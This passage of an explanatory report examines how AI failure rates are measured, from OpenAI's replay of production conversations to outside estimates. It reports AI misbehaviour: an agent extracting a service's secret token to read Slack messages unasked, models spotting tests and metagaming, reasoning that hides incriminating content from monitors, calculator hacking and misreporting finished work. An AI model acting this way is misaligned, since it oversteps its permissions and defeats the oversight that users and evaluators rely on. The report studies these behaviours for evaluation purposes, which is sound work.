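The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the production system, a problem it says it has since fixed. OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change.

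That optimism is reasonable for small updates. People probably used GPT-5.4 in much the same way as GPT-5.2, so old conversations were a good guide to new ones. But if a new model could manage someone's bank account, its users would send requests that don't appear in the old logs, and replaying those logs would miss them even if the simulation were perfect.

Before releasing a new model, developers can check the simulation by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model itself. If the replay doesn't reproduce the known failure rates, the forecasts for the new model need a wide margin of error. A match makes the forecasts more credible but doesn't prove them accurate, because the new model may use tools that the current one rarely uses.

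### One reply at a time

In each replay, the new model writes one reply to a history that another model wrote, so the simulation can't show how the user would have responded or how the new model's own mistakes might have built up. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

The limitation seems most serious for harms that develop slowly. For example, if the old model has encouraged a user's delusion for 60 turns, a new model that would have questioned it at turn five has to respond at turn 61 and may go along with it, which would make the forecast too high. The forecast would be too low if the new model were more inclined than the old one to encourage delusions, because many of the prefixes would come from conversations in which the old model had kept delusions from developing.

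The forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low, which fits the second pattern. But the test with GPT-5.4's own conversations suggests that at least part of the error came from the simulation itself. The prefixes from those conversations contain GPT-5.4's earlier replies, and using them instead of GPT-5.2's would have changed no forecast by more than a factor of about 2.5. This result may not hold for two models with very different personalities.

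### Finding new kinds of failure

Replaying ordinary traffic can reveal failures nobody thought to test for, which is the strongest argument for doing it. The one example so far is calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release. OpenAI points out that realistic prompts can bring out a behaviour even if it never occurred in the original conversations. Challenging Prompts would be less likely to reveal new failures, because each prompt was included because of a failure OpenAI already knew about.

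But calculator hacking was an unusually common failure, and an experiment in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card suggests that new kinds of failure are harder to grade. The company uses a model to monitor its coding agents and rate misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. When researchers removed the description of a category from the monitor's instructions, 95% of the cases it had previously rated 3 still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, and OpenAI says it is developing ways to bring unusual cases with lower ratings to their attention.

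### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and by the time of the replay the files and the network have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also be dangerous, since it might delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the coding agent Codex. The tool simulator could consult:

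- the original conversation, including what the real tools had returned
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only versions of network services.

The original conversation is useful partly because it records temporary faults, such as a service not responding. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulation in which every tool works would make the model look better than it is. But the record helps less if the new model takes a very different approach to the task.

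To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

This is a good result, but GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and a model may be poor at spotting output it made up itself. The tasks came from the subset for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code, so they may have been easier to simulate than the rest. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 gives more direct evidence. OpenAI reports that the misalignment rates in the replays were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

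### Why models recognise ordinary tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, this awareness has already affected some alignment test results. Williams and colleagues looked for this awareness in three ways, all using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They searched the model's reasoning text for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also searched for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

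| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

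The classifier's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations lack these cues because real users wrote the messages. The 5% of real conversations that it mistook for tests largely involved people doing homework or casually trying out the model.

GPT-5.2 may identify ordinary tests less often while working on them than the near-perfect scores suggest, because the classifier was prompted directly to make that judgement and a model working on a task may never make it. On the competition mathematics problems, for instance, the classifier labelled nearly every case as a test, but the model's own reasoning rarely mentioned grading or oversight.

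The table also has no row for Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations too. OpenAI says that its tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. Replay is therefore harder to recognise as a test than invented scenarios and exams are, but probably no harder than Challenging Prompts.

### How later system cards use the method

OpenAI began using representative prompts in system cards before the June study. In the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, it forecast that about 56 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, not counting protection from other safety systems. It called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. For example, the forecast showed a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms.

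In the GPT-5.6 card, published in July, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. That is 85% lower than the forecast for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI predicts in the same card that harassment won't change significantly between the two models, so most of the difference must come from changes in how it produced the estimates. The company says that because of such changes it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release, and it promises to make this a priority in future.

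The GPT-5.6 card improves the method by comparing simulations of the new and old models, so that errors affecting both largely cancel. It also reports how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known failure rates, with a median error of a factor of 1.2. Only two changes were statistically significant: sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and poor responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing several categories. With ten categories, this would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed.

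Challenging Prompts showed the opposite trend for sexual content, with failures falling slightly from 5.6% to 5.2%. OpenAI could show which test was right by publishing both models' production failure rates, measured with the same graders.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to coding work inside the company. OpenAI replayed 54,218 employee tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, although Astra searched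 for credentials more often.

A difference of 34 to 73 on the same tasks is too large to be chance. It is less certain that the difference reflects better behaviour, because Astra seems to have detected the simulation more often. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The judge comparing real and simulated work also picked Astra's simulated version as the real one only 42.6% of the time, so these replays were easier to spot than those in the June study.

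When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. It also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated traffic. These checks are useful, but they only catch awareness that the model puts into words. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor relies on to identify misaligned behaviour. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from failures that the monitor no longer detects. This is less likely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually recognise without the reasoning.

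Even so, Astra's awareness of being evaluated was much lower in the replays than in some purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

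### Related methods outside OpenAI

Meta's BlenderBot 3 team also replayed real messages with retrained models, but to compare training methods rather than to forecast failure rates in use.

The UK's AI Security Institute also used language models to simulate tools when it tested Astra, but its tests were invented cybersecurity exercises. According to the Astra card, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. The institute could not yet say how much this had affected Astra's behaviour.

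Test writers may be able to make invented scenarios more convincing. Igor Ivanov says he has built LURE, a set of tests for scheming that models can't distinguish from production data. Such tests could put a model in dangerous situations that hardly ever occur in real traffic. Unlike a sample of real conversations, though, they wouldn't show how often the model will meet those situations after release.

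## Reading the statistics companies publish

Most people meet a failure rate as a single percentage in a blog post or news story, without the pages of method that come with a system card. Seven questions help to establish what the percentage means:

1. What did the company count? Broken content rules, wrong answers and users in distress are all different.
2. Out of what? The denominator may be turns, conversations, users or something less familiar.
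3. Which users does the figure cover, and whom did the company leave out?
4. Over what period?
5. Who or what did the grading, and how often is the grader wrong?
6. How uncertain is the result?
7. Who can check it?

In May 2024 Google published a figure to defend AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. It had found a violation of its content policies on less than one in every 7 million unique queries that showed an overview. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance. For Anthropic's Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured how often conversations risk distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. The three publications answer the checklist very differently:

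| | Google | OpenAI | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | Overviews that broke content policy | Users and messages with signs of distress or attachment | Conversations with potential for "disempowerment" |
| Out of | Unique queries that showed an overview | Users active in a week, or messages | 1.5 million conversations |
| Users | Not stated | ChatGPT users | Consumer Claude.ai users, minus conversations with malicious intent |
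| Period | Not stated | An unspecified week | 12–19 December 2025 |
| Grader | Not stated | An automated system, not described in detail | Claude Opus 4.5, after screening by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | A warning that the figures may change materially | 95% intervals for sampling error |
| Who can check | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic, though the grading instructions are public |

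### Google's one in seven million

Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within weeks people were sharing screenshots of its mistakes. One overview drew on a satirical article to answer the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Others repeated jokes from forums, such as a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google replied that many of the screenshots were fakes and that some users had typed nonsensical searches, apparently to produce errors. It then gave its figure for policy violations.

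Google uses "violation" to mean an overview with "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative" information. An overview that gets a date wrong or misreads a web page is an error, but it probably breaks no content policy. An independent accuracy test therefore couldn't confirm or refute the violation figure. If outsiders found 100 wrong answers in 1,000 overviews, the violation rate could still be one in 7 million. Google's post gives no accuracy rate for AI Overviews. In it, Google says only that they are about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows extracts from web pages, and it gives no accuracy rate for those either.

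The denominator is just as important. A count of unique queries includes each distinct query once, however many people type it. Suppose 7 million unique queries account for 70 million searches, and one of those queries produces a violation. If one person typed that query once, users saw a violation in one of 70 million searches. If people typed it 7,000 times, they saw one in every 10,000 searches. Google's method would give a rate of one in 7 million unique queries in both cases.

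The rocks question shows how this can happen. According to Google, practically no one had asked it before the screenshots went viral. Many people presumably tried it afterwards, but it still counted as one unique query. Counting unique queries also gives odd, one-off queries, the kind people use for probing, more weight than they have among all searches. The rate per search could therefore be higher or lower than the published figure.

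It is also unclear how Google found the violations. By the rule of three, a random sample would need about 21 million unique queries with no violations to support a rate below one in 7 million. An automated grader could check that many, but even with a specificity of 99.99% it would wrongly flag about 700 acceptable overviews for every real violation. If Google instead counted only violations that users reported, it would have missed the rest, the same weakness as in Microsoft's "handful of examples".

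The figure lost more detail when others repeated it. Search Engine Land's *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews* reported that "only one in every 7 million unique queries" resulted in a violation, dropping both "less than" and the condition that the query showed an overview. The condition matters because Google chose not to show overviews for some searches, including many about breaking news. Those searches can't produce a bad overview, so counting them would make the rate look lower.

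### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI published its estimates on 27 October 2025. The last column below is a rough calculation from ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025, when users sent about 26 messages each per week:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Flagged messages per flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | About 4 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | About 9 |
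| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 5 |

The user shares are larger because one flagged message is enough to count a user for the week, even if that user's other messages are unflagged. Rounding makes the last column very approximate, and its first value could be anywhere from two to six. The second value is probably too high, because OpenAI counted users only for explicit signs of planning or intent but also counted messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

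News reports can easily mix up the units. DIGIT, for example, reported the 0.05% of messages as a share of conversations. The true share of conversations could be higher if the flagged messages were spread thinly over many chats, or lower if a few people sent long runs of them.

Readers also can't convert a weekly share into a yearly one without knowing how often the same people reappear. If the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning were the same people every week, the yearly share would be 0.15%, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 7.8%.

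None of these percentages is a failure rate. They describe the user's state, and ChatGPT may have replied well or badly. A chatbot that handled every crisis perfectly could have exactly the same figures, and they could rise because more people in distress had started to use it. The failure rate requires another number:

prevalence of bad replies = share of messages with signs of distress × share of those messages that get a bad reply

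OpenAI reports how much the last term changed but not its level. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 on 3 October reduced undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, compared with the version of 15 August. The share of replies that were undesired could have fallen from 50% to 17.5% or from 2% to 0.7%, which would mean very different risks for someone in danger.

The grader's errors also make the estimates less certain. OpenAI says in a footnote that catching a useful share of these conversations means tolerating some false positives, as in screening for a rare disease. If a grader wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, the false flags alone would make up 0.01% of messages, as much as the entire published share for psychosis and mania. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for either kind of error.

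### Why 92% compliance is not a success rate for users

The same post contains a second group of statistics, from tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Clinicians also compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

| Area | Fall in undesired replies in production | Compliance on hard test, before and after | Fall in failures on hard test | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians |
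|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% |

As with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI chose the cases behind the 92% because they were likely to produce bad replies. The remaining 8% is therefore not the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania whom ChatGPT fails, and multiplying it by the number of such users would give a meaningless result.

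Selecting cases in this way can also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose a model replies badly to certain prompts half the time, and the test keeps each prompt on which it failed once. The same model would pass half of them on the next attempt. Failures fell much more on the two tests OpenAI created for this update, on mental health and emotional reliance, than on its existing self-harm tests. In the addendum, pass rates on the two self-harm tests rose from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%, so failures fell by a little under half.

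The clinicians' results use a different baseline, GPT-4o, so they are not directly comparable with the others. They are valuable because people rather than models graded the replies, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair". That agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 if they judged about half of the replies undesirable.

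OpenAI also claims "over 95% reliability" in difficult long conversations, but doesn't say whether this is a percentage of replies or of conversations. If it is a percentage of replies, most conversations of 20 replies could still contain a bad one.

OpenAI has since published figures closer to what readers need, including the production rates in the study by Williams and colleagues. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but those rates cover only "Thinking" models, so they can't show whether the improvement of October 2025 lasted. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecasts poor replies on mental health in 0.02% to 0.03% of turns. That is higher than the 0.01% of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in 2025, so the category, the grader or the counting method must differ.

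### What Anthropic means by "potential"

Sharma and colleagues define three ways a conversation can *disempower* a user. The user may come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so the team rated the *potential* for each outcome as none, mild, moderate or severe.

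The paper compares this with a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls access to medicine and knows far more than the patient, which creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. Similarly, a user may let Claude make many decisions and be happy with the results.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of one in 6,000 for distorted actions, and the rate for value judgements was in between. BOOM describes the belief and action categories as "signs of reality distortion" and "action distortion", leaving out both "severe" and "potential".

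The categories also differ in how directly they measure Claude's behaviour. A conversation counts as severe for distorted beliefs only if Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information, which most written standards would class as a failure. In one group of these conversations, Claude endorsed users' claims that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, with words like "CONFIRMED". For value judgements and actions, the severe level mainly describes a user who hands over moral judgements or decisions across many areas of life, so those figures, like OpenAI's, partly measure how people behave.

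The team also looked for *actualized* disempowerment, meaning evidence in the transcript that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user expressing regret at having sent a message Claude wrote or reporting that they had acted on a false belief. They found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and for actions in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). They found none for value judgements.

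The team checked for actualized harm in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so the 0.048% with actualized harm aren't a subset of the 0.076% with severe potential. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 63%, but this isn't the share of severe cases that ended in harm. For actions, the actualized rate is about as high as the rate of severe potential.

Sharma and colleagues believe the actualized rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. This is likely, provided that the grader raised few false alarms. A rate of 0.018% is about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations, so wrongly flagging one conversation in 10,000 would account for more than half of those cases.

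More than 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, and the grader mistakenly rated one in 20 moderate cases as severe, the severe count would be 50% too high, even though each of those ratings was only one level off. The first-stage filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating. The published intervals don't account for either kind of error.

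The mix of topics affects these rates too. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and rarely had even moderate potential, while about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did. If software conversations contributed no severe cases, about 0.13% of the rest, or one in 790, would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. The paper applies its rates to an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which gives 76,000 severe cases. Claude's average could be a poor guide to ChatGPT even if the two models behaved identically, because programming is only a few per cent of ChatGPT messages.

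The study also reports a trend from a different set of data, conversations on which users had left feedback. Among these, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The paper does not attribute the increase to a particular model, because the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on complaints would have ranked them among Claude's better conversations.

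*Who's in Charge?* does better than the other two studies on the last question in the checklist. It appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and its grading instructions are published. Outsiders can run those instructions on public logs and examine the verdicts, but they can't check the 0.076% figure.

### Proportion, scale and selective publication

Companies have a reasonable case for publishing rates. Fake screenshots circulated, and even real cases don't show how often a chatbot fails. New York Times reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have had a crisis without a chatbot. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society,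 so any service with enough users will encounter it.

Critics reply that a small percentage of a huge number of users is still a lot of people. Assuming ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, The Decoder converts OpenAI's percentages into about 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. These figures are a useful correction to the word "rare", but they don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. The groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

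Clinicians quoted in the same Times investigation thought OpenAI might be understating the risk, since perhaps 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. That range is compatible with OpenAI's 0.07% because it covers everyone who might be susceptible, while OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of an emergency in their messages in one week.

The objection to selective publication is harder to answer. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021 and later left, responded in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted in condensed form as *Moral hazard*. He welcomed OpenAI's new statistics as a small step but criticised the company for leaving out past figures that would show whether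 things had improved. He called for regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. In comments reported by GMX, he asked what the public could do except take AI companies at their word.

OpenAI compared its October model with earlier ones only through percentage reductions and tests on hard cases. Adler is right that the public can't follow the rates over time from these. However, past shares of users in distress wouldn't have been enough to test Altman's claim, because they also depend on who is using ChatGPT. OpenAI would have had to publish the rate of bad replies before and after the update.

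A fixed schedule also prevents a company from making itself look better by choosing when to publish. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate stays at 10 per 100,000 turns for a year, and the company grades 100,000 turns every month. The monthly count will vary by chance, and the lowest of the 12 is more likely than not to be five or fewer. If the company published only that month's result, it could truthfully report half the real rate. Committing to report every quarter, with the standard and the grader fixed in advance, removes that option.

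Companies can fairly object that their methods improve, so new figures may not be comparable with old ones, as OpenAI warns in its post. A company could address this by keeping a sample from the earlier period, where its privacy rules permit, and regrading it with the new grader. It could then publish both the original and the new results for that sample alongside the figure for the current period.

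Outside checking has begun on a small scale. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out the terms for three outside research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic analysed about 250,000 conversations for each group. It could review the write-ups for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but the groups were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

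Before handing over the results, Anthropic removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of similar conversations, which held about 3% to 4% of the conversations. It says it shared most descriptions of misuse, withholding only the ones that explained how users got around its safeguards. This is sensible, but it could hide some of the adversarial conversations needed to count failures.

The appendix also warns that published figures can exaggerate harm. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation and don't offer "nothing notable" as an answer, it will name one every time. Anthropic adds that the descriptions of these groups sometimes "assume the worst". Readers should therefore apply the checklist to alarming statistics too, including those from a company's critics.

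### What California requires companies to report

Some campaigners doubt that voluntary reports will ever be enough. Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI's plans for "erotica" proves why trust isn't enough* used Adler's essay to argue for legislation. California had already passed a law on companion chatbots that includes a reporting duty, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. According to an analysis of a later bill, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can fall under this definition.

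From 1 July 2027, operators must send a yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must state how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for preventing the chatbot from producing replies about suicide. The law allows nothing else in the report.

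These reports won't provide a failure rate. Suppose one chatbot talks to 1,000 people in crisis and refers 900 of them, while another talks to 10,000 and also refers 900. Both operators would report 900 referrals, although the second chatbot missed 91% of the people who needed a referral. An operator would report zero if its chatbot never recognised a crisis or if its users never had one. The count could also rise because the operator gained users or because its detection became more sensitive. To interpret the count, the public would need the number of users and an estimate of how many crises the system missed.

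According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second number would have been much closer to a count of failures, though it still lacked a denominator and would have included replies that raised the subject appropriately. That version also required regular audits by independent third parties. The law as passed requires neither the two counts nor the audits.

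SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026, brought back audits. It covers children's use of companion chatbots, and lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The bill leaves the reporting section of SB 243 unchanged, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027, it requires operators that admit children to assess the risks before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each kind of harm, but these tests can use invented or difficult cases, so the assessment need not include a rate from production traffic.

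National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the first independent audits are due by January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that comes later, and then every two years. Operators must send a summary to the state's attorney general and publish a shorter one, with an exemption until 2032 for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. The attorney general can demand the full audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. Auditors check whether the operator has policies that comply with the law and follows them. They could approve an operator's crisis procedure without estimating how many children in crisis got a bad reply.

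## What outsiders can measure without private logs

Researchers, journalists and campaigners who want to know a chatbot's failure rate usually have no access to its logs. Instead, they replay public conversations, sample what the chatbot posts in public, study transcripts that users donate, or pose as users themselves. In one lawsuit, newspapers asked a court for the logs. All of these methods can produce alarming figures, but most can't show how often the chatbot fails in real use.

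### Replaying WildChat

Deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next reply to a real conversation, works with any collection of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tried it with WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of its conversations with five OpenAI reasoning models and had another model grade the replies for 19 kinds of failure. They compared the results with the failure rates in ChatGPT's traffic, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. Only OpenAI could make that comparison, because outsiders don't have the production rates.

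For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Because the rates span four orders of magnitude, the estimates can separate common failures from rare ones, but they are far too coarse for most other purposes. If an outside researcher found 30 failures per 100,000 replies, a threefold error would put the production rate between 10 and 90. That would be enough to cast doubt on a company's claim of one per 100,000, but not to check whether an update had cut failures by a third.

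OpenAI has published two sets of figures for this test, one in the blog post by Sheahan and Carroll and one in the paper by Williams and colleagues. They differ mainly because the blog post covers more models:

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error when the grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Average error when it doesn't | 3.1× | 4.0× |

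These rows cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, where the reasoning text matters most. If both sources averaged in the same way, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have been around five- or sixfold to raise the average that much. The method may therefore be less reliable on an unfamiliar model than the paper's figures suggest.

Across all kinds of failure, the paper reports an average error of 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent production data. It also tests whether replays can be used to identify which of two models fails less often. Replays of WildChat identified the correct model 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is a real signal but a weak basis for telling the public which model is safer.

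Outside researchers can't normally see a model's reasoning, but the loss from this was modest, and Williams and colleagues found that it was not statistically significant. But it varied a lot by category. In the blog post, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the reasoning expressed doubt.

Failures in agentic work were much harder to predict. Sheahan and Carroll put six of the 19 categories in this group, including misreporting finished work and promising to work in the background, and report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure is inconsistent with a simple average error factor of three or four across all categories. An error factor is never below 1, so if six categories were 37 times worse than the other 13, the overall average would be at least 12. The 37 probably comes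 from a different calculation, perhaps one dominated by a few very large errors, and is best read as "far worse". Agentic failures were hard to predict because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and hardly any involved tools.

One encouraging result was that GPT-5.1 presented calculations as searches at a similar rate in the WildChat replay and in production, even though people wrote the WildChat messages long before the model existed. An outsider with WildChat and a good audit might have found this behaviour.

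This evidence validates the method only for OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues note that WildChat came from older versions of ChatGPT, so it may predict OpenAI's failures better than other companies'. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. They had no production rates for the other companies, so they could only compare the models' ranking with one based on scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

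That striking agreement may be due more to Petri than to WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores could largely reflect everyday faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare and serious ones it was built to find. They also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Even if the ranking is correct, the rates could still be badly wrong. To validate the rates for Claude or Gemini, Anthropic or Google would have to repeat OpenAI's comparison and publish the size of the errors. They could do this without releasing any conversations.

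Outsiders may also get less accurate results than OpenAI did with the same data, because OpenAI ran its replays through the safety systems that surround ChatGPT, and a researcher who calls a model through the API may get it without some of them. A replay cannot show how many of a chatbot's current users are probing it, because the replayed conversations come from people who used WildChat in 2023 and 2024.

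### Sampling what Grok posted in public

Most chatbots reply in private, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), also replies publicly on the social network X, where outsiders can collect its output. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American campaign group, used this public output to estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The period began on 29 December 2025, when a new feature made it easy to edit other people's photos.

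The method was a textbook extrapolation. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted. About 65% were sexualised, and 101 appeared to show children. Multiplying those shares by the total gives the two estimates:

4.6 million × 65% ≈ 3 million

4.6 million × (101 / 20,000) ≈ 23,000

The first figure has a small sampling error, about 30,000 images either way. The second rests on 101 cases, so its sampling error is proportionally larger, with a 95% interval of about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

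The definition of "sexualised" matters much more than the sampling error. CCDH's category included people in swimwear and underwear, so it was wider than many readers would assume. At about the same time, the New York Times used a narrower category and a slightly shorter period, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The gap between that and CCDH's 65% shows how little the precision of a large sample helps when people disagree about what to count.

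CCDH also didn't have the users' requests or the original photos, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people who had not consented, or how many of the photos were already revealing before Grok edited them. Refused requests leave no image, so the 65% is a share of the images Grok produced, not the share of requests it fulfilled. The sample also omits images users made privately in Grok's own app. It covers the height of a craze, so scaling it up to a yearly total would be a mistake.

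Even so, this is the closest outsiders have come to counting failures in real use. The total is the right figure to report because the people harmed were the ones in the pictures, even though users presumably requested nearly all the images and so arguably provoked the failures. Oregon and Virginia have since sued over sexualised images of children made with Grok, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

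### Transcripts that users donate

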